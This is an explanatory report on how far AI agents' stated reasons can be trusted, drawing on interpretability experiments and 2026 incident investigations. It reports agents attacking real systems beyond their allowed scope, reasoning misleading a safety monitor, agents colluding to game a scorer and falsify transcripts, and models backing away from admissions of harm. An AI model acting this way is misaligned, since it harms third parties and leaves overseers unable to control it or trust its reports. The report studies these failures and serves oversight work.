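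CHIVE also found a model giving a misleading reason. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched on, had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. When *Phineas and Ferb* was first in the list, the model chose it in 30 of 30 responses and wrote in its reasoning that the show was a big hit. When the show was moved to the end, the model chose it in only four. The show was just as famous in both versions, so its fame can't explain the difference.

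Most of these investigations concern short chatbot replies, and Karvonen and colleagues ran the models without reasoning in their main experiments, so the results can't show how often coding agents give wrong reasons. The researchers rely only on the measured effects of the edits. They don't assume CHIVE's written explanations are correct, since many are probably incomplete or partly wrong.

### Tools that read activations

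If a tool could find the cause in a model's activations, an engineer might not need to rerun the model. Karvonen and colleagues tested three such tools:

- An **activation oracle** is a model trained to answer questions about activations. An engineer could give it the activations from the moment before the deletion and ask what the agent was considering.
- A **natural-language autoencoder** writes a description of an activation in ordinary words. Autoencoders in general learn to compress information and then reconstruct it, and here the compressed form is text.
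- A **sparse autoencoder** breaks an activation into a small number of features from a large learned set. Each feature has a label, such as "deadlines" or "software tests", usually written by another model.

A predicting agent received a transcript and a claim that a certain edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. Some agents could also consult one of the tools up to five times. The scores below, for predictions about Gemma 3 27B, measure how often an agent rated a true claim as more likely than a false one. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect ranking 1.

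| What the agent could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Transcript and activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Transcript and natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Transcript and sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved on reading the transcript. Their output usually described both the factor and the behaviour, but not whether one caused the other. When the edit did change the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output included the causal link only 0.6% of the time. In the billing case, such a tool might show that the agent was representing both the deadline and the idea of an obsolete test. The engineer would already know that from the transcript and would still have to find out which one mattered.

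The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions could also mislead the predicting agent. In one case, Gemma had to look up a streamer's goals on Twitch, but the user hadn't named a channel. Gemma chose "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. Changing that default stopped Gemma from choosing it. But the descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the agent wrongly concluded that the default didn't matter.

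The same kinds of tool had helped in earlier tests, where researchers trained a model to have a secret habit and investigators tried to find it. In those tests the tools could reveal an idea that appeared nowhere in the prompt, whereas the causes CHIVE finds are already in the prompt. Transformer Circuits Thread, a series of articles from Anthropic's interpretability researchers, describes how natural-language autoencoders were used to investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. Their output suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. The eventual explanation was faulty training data. But when Karvonen and colleagues gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour, both included that explanation among their first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts.

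### How far the negative result goes

In the blog post accompanying *Would this change your answer?*, the researchers give several reasons to limit their conclusion. They could score the tools only on questions a rerun can answer, but developers most need the tools when no clean rerun is possible. CHIVE's behaviours are also fairly simple, and a more sophisticated action, such as writing code to fool a grader, may be represented more clearly in the activations. Finally, developers often use the tools to find out what a model believed, such as whether it knew it was being tested, and this can be useful even without proof that the belief caused anything.

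The experiment also tested only tools that read activations, and better tools might find causal links that these miss. The researchers still consider the failure on simple behaviours discouraging for harder ones, and they treat causal claims based on such tools as only suggestive. This caution seems right, because the explanation "the agent believed the test was obsolete" reassures a user only if the agent would have kept the test without that belief.

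In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of tools on models whose real rules they knew. They trained 720 copies of a small Gemma model to make yes-or-no decisions from ten pieces of information, such as whether to buy a car given its colour and horsepower. Each copy followed a hidden rule that used one to four of those pieces. A third of the copies learned to explain the rule correctly, a third to give a false explanation based on other information, and a third learned no explanation. An agent then saw ten decisions, sometimes with extra help, and predicted others.

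| What the predicting agent had | Model trained without explanations | Model trained to explain correctly | Model trained to explain falsely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten decisions only | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Decisions and the model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Decisions and relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Decisions and sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |

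A correct explanation was more useful than any tool, but the agent couldn't tell which explanations were correct. Only the gradient-based tools, including relevance patching, reliably helped. A gradient estimates how much the output would change if one part of the input changed slightly, so these tools approximate a counterfactual test. That may be why they did better than tools that only describe what the model is representing. Zhong and colleagues found that the gradient scores largely reflected whether a piece of information was part of the rule, while the other tools' scores hardly did.

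The gains were only 3 to 5 percentage points in the main comparisons, even though the rules were simple and every possible cause was labeled. A coding run has no such list of possible causes, so these tools may help even less there.

### Training models to predict the result

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's experiments as training data. They showed a model its own response and a proposed edit, asked whether the edit would change its behaviour, and trained it on the measured answer. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 such questions and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. The larger model had investigated its own behaviour, so finding the causes didn't require a stronger model.

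Both models became better at predicting the effects of new edits, including edits to simulated conversations from a source not used in training. They improved unevenly on questions about planted hints. In one test, a user gave an opinion on whether someone had behaved badly, and the model had to predict whether its verdict would change without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes every time. Afterwards, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and in 9% of those where it hadn't. The larger model still answered yes too rarely, doing so in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered.

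On new investigations, the trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. They also showed no sign of privileged access. When the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same facts about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the same held with the roles reversed. This conflicts with the advantage that Li and colleagues found for the same two models on hint questions, and the researchers don't know why the results differ.

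When the researchers trained the models to write full explanations instead, the explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits. But they made strong models' predictions less accurate, because the explanations often described specific causes confidently and wrongly. Until the explanations improve, a developer who can rerun an agent should use its explanation to decide which edit to try first.

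## What did investigators find when they tested agents' reasons after real break-ins?

In July 2026, Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests of their hacking skills. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent breaks into a practice machine to retrieve hidden data. Like coding agents, the models ran commands in a loop, in this case for 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic had told them they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access.

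Two of the models repeatedly wrote that the systems they were attacking were simulated. Anthropic could test that reason more thoroughly than most users because it had access to the models' raw reasoning and could rerun them.

### Anthropic's first explanation

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, described attacks by three models:

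- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public code repository. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the agent used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model lost contact with its practice target, went looking for it, and broke into an unrelated company's systems.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched that of its fictional target.

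Anthropic attributed the attacks mainly to Claude's belief that the real systems were part of the exercise, since the models had been told there was no internet. The company therefore considered the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Its evidence for this belief came largely from the models' written reasoning.

On September 9, after a longer investigation, Anthropic wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". It now blamed the models' biased reasoning, meaning that they interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and their recklessness, meaning that they were willing to risk harm to finish the task.

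The July report had also described the research model's behaviour as somewhat reassuring, because this model, the newest of the three, stopped its attack when it recognised a real company. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns, so the original stop may have been luck.

### What Mythos 5 wrote as it worked

Early in its run, Mythos 5 noticed a website's defences against bots and wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet". In its next piece of reasoning, it wrote that publishing its package on the real repository would be a real attack and not okay. It then decided that it was probably in a simulation. According to Anthropic's July report, the reasons it gave were that it didn't recognise the site's security certificates, which were genuine, and that the system clock showed 2026, which was correct.

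Anthropic went through the rest of the reasoning to see how the model had interpreted the results of its commands. The model clearly treated the results as a sign of the real internet for only three actions (1%). For 72% of actions it described the results as part of the simulation, and for 27% it didn't say whether they were real or simulated. Anthropic then showed the same results, one at a time, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the results likely to come from real systems.

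The gap between 1% and 79% overstates the bias somewhat. Anthropic directly asked the copies, but not the agent, whether each result looked real. The copies also hadn't read the instructions that gave the agent a good reason to expect a simulation.

But that reason should have become less convincing as the run went on. Suppose an agent starts out thinking it has a 5% chance of being on the real internet, and each result it sees is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation. One such result raises the chance to about 10%, five independent ones raise it to 63%, and ten raise it to 98%. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions. It could keep its first conclusion only by assuming that a simulation would produce the same results, and Anthropic found that it never systematically tested that assumption.

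The reasoning was convincing enough to mislead a monitor. Anthropic gave the transcript to a model it uses to look for dangerous behaviour in finished runs, and this monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions. It flagged about 50% when it saw the transcript without the agent's reasoning. In the research model's case, the reasoning helped the monitor, which caught the attack only because the agent had noticed the harm and written about it.

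### What Mythos 5 said when asked

Anthropic also stopped the transcript at many points, inserted a question from a user, and sampled the model's answers. Shortly after the agent committed to its plan, up to 88% of the answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. That share fell to about 15% by action 250 and later almost to zero, although signs that the internet was real kept accumulating.

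The run was long enough that the harness compacted the transcript twice, replacing earlier text with a summary. After the second compaction, the share of answers acknowledging real effects jumped to about 40%. A new summary shouldn't change a settled belief much, so the answers probably depended heavily on the text in the model's context at the time.

Admissions of possible harm rose from 13% to 27% when the question described the reply as a private note that operators wouldn't read. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the model holds back such concerns when it communicates with people, though it doesn't consider the effect large. Asking "What's going on?" also often produced a different account from asking directly about the internet.

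In some answers, Mythos 5 conceded a small chance of real harm, and Anthropic asked why it was carrying on. The model backed away from its admission in 56% of these cases, and stopped or scaled back its actions in only 7%. In one exchange, it had put the chance that its target was real at 5%, but when challenged, it called that figure "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

Anthropic argues that when two answers contradict each other, at least one can't be an honest report of what the model believes. That is a little too strong, because an honest person can revise an estimate. But the model received no new evidence about the target when it was challenged. It was only told that the estimate didn't fit the action, and it usually resolved the conflict by changing the estimate.

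### Changing the evidence

If Mythos 5 went ahead because it believed the systems were simulated, it should have gone ahead less often when that belief weakened. Anthropic tested this by resampling from two points in the transcript, one while the agent was still exploring and one just before it committed to publishing the package. The researchers added signs that the systems were real, such as genuine certificate details, to some versions and signs that the systems were fake to others.

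Just before the commitment, evidence that the target was real raised how often the model wrote that it might be, from about 11% of runs to 88%. But the model still took actions outside its test environment in about 45% of runs, whichever evidence it saw. In one rerun, it described the target as real "or a very complete simulation" and wrote that it was "proceeding regardless".

When Anthropic instead added one line bluntly stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never published the package by the original route. In 22% of runs, though, it looked for a simulated place to publish it.

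These results suggest that the model only needed to think a simulation was possible, not likely. The stated reason did affect its behavior, because the original attack stopped when the model could no longer use that reason. But ordinary evidence made no difference, though a reader of the trace would have expected it to. The blunter edit described the host as "not a range replica", which implies both that it was real and that it was outside the exercise, so some of the edit's effect may have come from clarifying what the agent was allowed to attack.

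After the model acted in the reruns, Anthropic asked it whether it might be affecting real people or systems. Across both points in the transcript, 17% of answers acknowledged this possibility when the researchers had added evidence of reality, compared with 10% when they had changed nothing and 3% when they had added evidence of a simulation. These figures are highly uncertain. Still, an investigator who relied on the answers would have missed much of the doubt the model expressed in its reasoning.

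### Signs of unspoken doubt

Anthropic looked for further doubts in the model's activations, using natural-language autoencoders and a simpler tool that measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually precede a particular word. When Mythos 5 wrote that its environment was simulated, the simpler tool found signs of words the model hadn't written there, such as "probably" and "perhaps", at 11.6% of positions in the text, compared with 8.2% in a control sample.

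The autoencoders' output described something as real for 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated. In one case, the model wrote that it was on a simulated payment page, but the autoencoder's description mentioned a real one. Anthropic gives no control figure, and "real" might mean only that the page worked.

The tool's descriptions of the model's answers sometimes mentioned "building a justification for continuing". They did so consistently for 103 of 2,430 answers in which the model called its actions harmless. But the model was writing an argument for continuing, so the tool may have described the text rather than a hidden motive. Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own. They are even weaker as evidence about causes, because tools of this kind predicted what would change Gemma's behaviour no better than a careful reading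 of the transcript did.

### The research model and the missing way out

The internal research model did more to check whether the system was real. It wrote about 50,000 tokens of reasoning while running tests, and concluded that it was in a sealed copy of the entire internet. Its reading of the evidence was also biased. Its reasoning treated 31% of the evidence as pointing to a real system, while a separate copy of the model put the figure at 66%.

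When Anthropic asked the model whether its reasoning had been biased, it admitted at least some bias every time. In 28% of its answers, it also decided that the internet was real after all. These answers look more honest than those of Mythos 5, but Anthropic's published example question is leading. In it, Anthropic told the model that it had explained away evidence that the system was real, then asked whether that was biased. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also admitted bias nearly every time when Anthropic placed them in the same transcripts, which they hadn't written. The admissions may therefore show only that a model can recognise bad reasoning when someone points it out.

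The model said it had stopped because it recognised a real company. That recognition did influence its decision, although it was usually not enough to make the model stop. The model stopped in 5.5% of reruns that used the company's real name, but in none when the researchers replaced the name with an invented one. When they began the model's reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, it stopped in every rerun.

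Anthropic doesn't know whether the model would have stopped eventually in the other reruns. If each stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, the model would have had about an even chance of stopping within 120 actions. But if whatever kept it going in one stretch also kept it going in the next, it might never have stopped.

Another experiment found that the model was also influenced by having no way to quit, which had nothing to do with whether the internet was real. Anthropic gave it a command for ending the exercise if the environment had failed, and promised not to penalise it for a justified use. In every rerun from the point where the model lost its original target, it gave up within four turns. A reader could not have learned from its arguments about a sealed replica how much the lack of an exit mattered. In a fourth incident, which Anthropic found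 in August, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon an impossible task, but the command didn't work, and the model then attacked outside systems.

### A reason that held up better

Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real website with real users, but treated it as part of the exercise because it could reach the site from the test network and the name matched. It never cited a simulation as its reason. When questioned, it called the company real 89% of the time and claimed to have authorisation 75% of the time.

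Based on these answers, more evidence that the company was real should not change the agent's behavior, but evidence that the agent lacked permission should make it stop. Anthropic's reruns confirmed this.

| What the researchers added | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 acted on the real site |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing a long-established business | 67% |
| A notice on the site that access was not permitted | 23% |
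| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Most of the remaining 23% only read pages or data. The agent's belief that it had permission is the best supported of the reasons stated in the three incidents, though a prohibition might also have stopped an agent that had never thought about permission. In further reruns, Opus 4.7 questioned the site's ownership or its own authorisation only 1.5% of the time.

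When Anthropic asked Opus 4.7 who exactly had granted the permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, the model conceded every time that the permission did not extend that far. An investigator who asked only that question would have concluded that the agent knew it was trespassing, while one who asked only whether it was authorised would usually have concluded that it had acted in good faith.

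### Belief, rationalisation or momentum?

Mythos 5's behaviour has three possible explanations. It may have sincerely believed it was in a simulation and reached that belief through biased reasoning. It may have used the idea of a simulation to justify actions it would have taken anyway. Or it may have kept going because of the steps it had already taken, whatever it believed.

Some evidence suggests that the agent sincerely believed it was in a simulation. Its instructions implied this, and it abandoned its original route when told plainly that the host was real. Anthropic also found no sign in the reasoning that the model knew it was misleading anyone. The main evidence for rationalisation comes from the resampling, where the model's stated confidence changed much more than its actions did. Its habit of lowering its estimate when challenged is also consistent with rationalisation.

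To test for momentum, Anthropic's researchers inserted a reminder from the user that only the systems named in the task were in scope. They placed it near the points where the agent took harmful actions, and varied how many of the agent's turns came between the reminder and the rerun.

| Turns between the reminder and the rerun | Reruns that stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
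| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

Most of the drop in the reminder's effect came after a single turn of the agent's own activity. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect", saw the same pattern in the other two incidents, and suspects that it also shaped how the agent interpreted new evidence. The cause is less certain. Models may simply give more weight to the most recent message. The agent had probably also ignored the reminder in the turns that followed it, and a model may keep acting the same way to stay consistent, as DeepSeek R1 seemed to when it concealed exam tampering by a "previous instance" of itself. Researchers could help separate these explanations by attributing those turns to another agent or filling them with harmless activity.

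Momentum can't be the full explanation, because it doesn't account for why the agent chose the plan. Other models also behaved differently when given the same history. In reruns from the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan, Mythos 5 declined to take the next step about 23% of the time, Mythos 5.1 about 85% of the time, and Opus 5 every time. The difference must come largely from the models, although a model might be less influenced by steps that another model wrote.

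Part of that difference may go back to training. When Anthropic trained Mythos 5, it left out some exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, because it suspected they made the model lazy. It later trained another version from the same midpoint with a wider set of such exercises. Another model rated both versions for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, and the later version averaged about 2.8, compared with about 4.1 for Mythos 5. Anthropic thinks leaving the exercises out was a mistake that probably contributed, but it found no single root cause.

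The three readings are compatible. Most likely, Mythos 5 had a strong tendency to keep working on its task, each step made the next more likely, and this tendency also biased its conclusions about its surroundings. It may have had no more accurate belief to hide. For preventing a repeat, whether the agent's belief was sincere matters less than the finding that ordinary evidence against it didn't change what the agent did.

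### Why Anthropic still trusts what models write

Anthropic says that in practice it trusts reasoning traces and follow-up answers the most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. Resampling and activation tools don't depend on a model's account of itself, but their results are sensitive to details of the set-up and leave more room for interpretation. For example, edited transcripts can look unnatural, and a rerun from the middle of an attack carries over everything the agent has already done.

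These warnings about resampling are fair, but familiarity is a weak reason to prefer a source. In July, Anthropic read the traces and drew a conclusion that it had to withdraw, and the reruns did much to show what was wrong with it. Anthropic is most confident in results that compare the same grading model's judgements across conditions, as the resampling experiments do. The traces were still necessary, because without them nobody would have known to test whether the agent's belief that it was in a simulation mattered.

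### Disapproval without restraint

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident the same month, during a hacking exercise in which it had deliberately given agents internet access. UK AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), those 17 actions came from nine of the model's 43 runs. In the worst case, the agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused the code. The institute found no resulting harm. Unlike Anthropic in July, UK AISI wrote that it couldn't yet be certain what the agent had believed.

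*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute later replayed the attack in a simulation. The replay started just before the agent submitted its code, from the summary produced by compaction. The original summary included the agent's earlier assumption, because it called real people "personas". The researchers replaced such words with neutral ones, then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise.

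The researchers let the model continue from each edited summary for up to 50 turns, and separately asked it whether an attack would be in scope and would harm a real person. After about four additions to the summary, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. But with all 16 additions, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

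Five of the six other models in the main comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm a real person. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, possibly because it more often suspected that someone was testing its conduct. The size of the gap depended on the question asked. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear gaps in just three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

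The models may not have considered harm when they did what they condemned, since a direct question makes a model consider harm but the task may not. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. If an engineer asks an agent after an accident whether its action was dangerous, the agent may therefore correctly say yes, but that answer doesn't show that it considered the danger at the time or that it will hold back next time.

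Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the arguments that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all for the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited the fact that the maintainer's project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but many human developers' projects have one. In 34%, it argued that the exercise had to be solvable, which assumes that attacking the maintainer was the intended solution.

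The researchers see this as evidence of "motivated reasoning", in which the usefulness of a conclusion influences whether the model reaches it. Mythos 5 used more invalid arguments than less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. However, the count is not quite independent evidence, because a model that more often concludes that the maintainer is simulated will also give more arguments for it, and here every such argument led to a false conclusion. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence that training causes this behavior is indirect.

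In a further test with 100 simulated scenarios, models also gave reasons for not completing an attack. Opus 5 and several other models mainly wrote that the attack would be harmful or out of scope. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mainly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target, but Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that models that cite obstacles might attack more often when attacks are easier. Rerunning the scenarios without the obstacles would test that.

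### Inferring motives in the Hugging Face attack

In July, in the largest of the summer's incidents and the hardest to test, agents that OpenAI was evaluating on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found in six days at OpenAI. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

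The investigators inferred the agents' motives from about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning and from more than 70,000 messages and files. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and wanted to trick the automated scorer into passing them. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked and less to steal solutions. Agents recognised that the attack was out of scope but reasoned that it would help the other agents on the board.

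Evidence beyond the agents' stated motives supports this conclusion. The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answers, so they had little to gain by stealing them. They still expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, which gave them a reason to study the scorer. The messages are also useful evidence because agents acted on them, for example by taking on tasks that others had assigned.

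Agents often wrote openly in their reasoning about faking the record of their actions, and they showed little interest in disguising the reasoning itself. One wondered, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" METR isn't sure why the agents thought the scorer would ignore their reasoning. An agent that expects nobody to read its reasoning has less incentive to write it for show, although it can still be wrong about its own motives.

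The transcripts were a less dependable record of the agents' actions than usual, because some agents found a way to make a transcript show one command while a different one ran. The investigators found signs of this in about 7% of transcripts. All the cases they saw were small, obvious tests, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones. An action log is a good check on an agent's statements only if the agent can't alter it.

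The investigators did not confirm the agents' motives with a counterfactual test. OpenAI had deactivated the research model behind about 95% of the agents, so the investigators couldn't question or rerun it. One informative experiment would have been to tell the agents that the scorer didn't read transcripts, which METR understands was true, and see whether they still attacked. The investigation also covered only a limited period and did not examine how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

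Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to read them and could check only part of that work. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analysing agent's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysing agent suggested that the first analysing agent might have treated the act as more serious than it was, because the other agents on the board had approved it. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had deliberately misled the investigators.

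## How can developers use stated reasons to diagnose failures?

After its models' break-ins, Anthropic could read the models' raw reasoning and rerun them many times. A developer whose agent has just broken something usually has only an action log and an open session, and has other work to do. The agent's explanation can still save the developer time, mainly by suggesting what to check first.

### What developers do now

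Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them at one company. These developers set limits and planned the task with the agent beforehand, but did most of their checking after it had finished. They rarely watched the agent work, and most never chose to read its reasoning. One estimated that agents are wrong about why they did something 10% of the time, and added, "It is very confident, so you don't get to know." That estimate is hard to trust, because a developer can't count wrong explanations that sound as confident as correct ones.

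Watching was more common in the survey reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), where 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. The most common reason for intervening, which 65% gave, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because people can watch output without reading the reasoning, and the interviewed developers gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly.

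The interviewed developers also relied on shortcuts. Several treated the agent's plan as an accurate account of its work, although agents in the SWE-chat sessions left more than a quarter of their planned steps undone. Another skimmed the agent's reasoning and its changes to confirm that "it did the right thing based on what it said". An agent that calls a test obsolete and then deletes it would pass that check. One developer gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. This is reassuring if the agents make independent mistakes, but two agents that read the same misleading comment may both repeat it.

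Better displays might help, but they can also make people too confident. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 people, on an agent that mainly uses a web browser. In the first study, one participant read in the agent's trace that it had added three items to a shopping cart and believed it, but the cart contained only two.

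In the next study, participants judged finished answers using different summaries. They recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, which may explain some of the gap. But participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable, and the flowchart showed little else.

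The researchers then built an interface around requirements and assumptions. It helped participants find errors faster, by about 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent than people using the original display, by about 0.85 standard deviations. These figures are rough because the study had so few participants, but they suggest that developers shouldn't treat a feeling of understanding as evidence that a diagnosis is right.

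Records of real sessions have a different limitation. Tang and colleagues studied 20,574 sessions but counted a problem only if the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it had done, so their data omit failures that nobody noticed. Anyone investigating a failure can still learn from their method. They had a model read each session as a whole, because an objection in the eighth turn may make sense only alongside an instruction from the third.

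### A diagnostic procedure

The experiments on agents' answers suggest an order for investigating a failure. Some evidence supports each step, but the sequence as a whole is an untested proposal.

1. Save the transcript and the state of the files.
2. Read the action log and the changed files before asking the agent anything.
3. Ask an open question, such as "What happened here?", before any pointed one.
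4. Ask the same question in several fresh copies of the session and compare the answers.
5. Treat each reason as a hypothesis, and write down what it predicts.
6. Check the factual parts of each answer against the log.
7. Change the suspected cause and run the task again.

The developer should save the evidence first because it is easy to lose. An agent that learns it has broken something may start repairing it, and a few more turns may trigger compaction. The developer should also save the standing instructions, the settings, the exact model version and any uncommitted changes, because a rerun needs all of them. If files are missing, the developer should stop the agent immediately, since new files can overwrite deleted data that recovery software might still retrieve.

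A developer who has read the log can recognise a false answer and is less likely to adopt the agent's view of events. Mythos 5's reasoning misled the monitor that checked its attack, so it makes sense to read the commands and their results before the reasoning. In the billing case, the log shows two failed repairs just before the agent deleted the test. A developer who has seen them has another possible explanation for the deletion when the agent calls the test obsolete.

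Pointed questions can suggest an answer to the agent. "Did you delete the test because of the deadline?" mentions a cause that the agent might never have raised, so a yes would mean little. Pointed questions are more useful after the agent has answered open questions, especially when developers can check the answers against the log. One example is "Did you check whether the migration had finished?", since any check would have left a tool call.

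Each answer joins the transcript and can influence the next one. The copies should therefore start from the moment before the first question, without access to tools, so that they can't change the files while they answer. Suppose eight of ten copies blame the comment and two blame the deadline. The developer then has two hypotheses to test, but the comment isn't four times as likely to be the cause, because all ten answers come from the same model reading the same text. If the ten copies give five different reasons, a developer who asked only once would have received one of them more or less at random.

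Developers can also give the transcript to a different model and ask it why the agent acted as it did. If that model suggests the same reasons, the agent's answers probably contain nothing that a reader couldn't infer from the transcript.

Checking the facts can rule out a stated reason without rerunning the agent. Suppose the agent says, "I deleted the test because a comment called the rules old." This implies that the comment exists and that the agent opened the file containing it before deleting the test. If the log shows that the agent never opened the file, the reason is probably wrong. If both facts check out, the comment could have caused the deletion, but so could something else, such as a deadline. Developers can separate the two causes only by rerunning the agent with and without each of them and comparing how often it deletes the test.

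### How much checking a failure deserves

For a small bug, the first three steps are usually enough. If an agent has called a function by the wrong name, the developer can look at the change, ask one question, correct the name and run the tests. The tests show whether the correction works, and it hardly matters why the agent got the name wrong. Running each of two versions thirty times to find out why would cost $120, at an assumed $2 per run, which is far more than the answer is worth.

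The whole procedure is worth the $120 when a failure is expensive, such as a lost database, or when a small failure keeps coming back, such as an agent repeatedly rewriting code nobody asked it to touch. Short tasks also cost little to rerun.

Many developers already do a rough version of the last step. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues found that an agent that had gone off course rarely recovered when given better context, so the developer would stop it, edit the prompt and start again. If the new run succeeds, the edit may have removed the cause of the failure, or the agent may just have chosen differently this time. Rerunning the old prompt a few times would help the developer tell which.

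### The case of the 48,000 deleted files

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports that the post has since been deleted, and Antipov (2026) notes in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* that nobody has independently confirmed the loss.

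The agent was repairing software that analyses historical data on stock options. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had told it to copy the files it needed, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The first 10 of 11 tasks went well. The last was to rebuild the "mirror", a copy of the project used for testing. The agent found that the existing script couldn't update the mirror in place, so it wrote its own script to delete the old mirror.

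The mirror contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but redirect to other folders. These led to the live project, and the script followed them and deleted the files it found there. When the script had finished, the agent told the developer to stop and read its message, and wrote that it had broken something.

Most of the diagnosis can be checked without the agent's help.

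| Finding | Where the evidence lies |
|---|---|
| The script deleted 55,550 files | The script's own log |
| 7,332 of them belonged to the old mirror, and the other 48,218 to the live project | The script's log and the developer's knowledge of the project |
| The mirror contained junctions that led to the live project | The file system |
| The script followed the junctions | The script's code and the location of the missing files |
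| Git still listed thousands of file names but had lost the contents | The project's Git folder |
| Something had gone wrong | The agent's message |
| Why the agent wrote a script that followed junctions | Not established |

The agent's message seems to have been true, and it was useful as an alarm, although the deletion was already over. But Antipov quotes no reason from the agent for writing the script that way, and attributes the account of the junctions to the developer's analysis. The log also needs some caution because the agent wrote the script that produced it, so a mistake in the script could have affected the count. The files left on disk and the harness's record of the script's code would be better evidence.

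SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports that the agent failed to recognise the junctions as links. That is plausible, but the deleted files alone don't prove it. The agent may never have looked for junctions. It may have seen them and assumed that its deletion command would leave their targets alone, as some commands do. Or it may have found them during an earlier task and lost that information when the harness shortened the conversation. If asked, the agent could give any of these reasons convincingly.

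A developer could safely test whether the saved script follows junctions by running it in a practice folder containing one junction that leads to worthless files. One run should be enough, because an ordinary script normally does the same thing every time.

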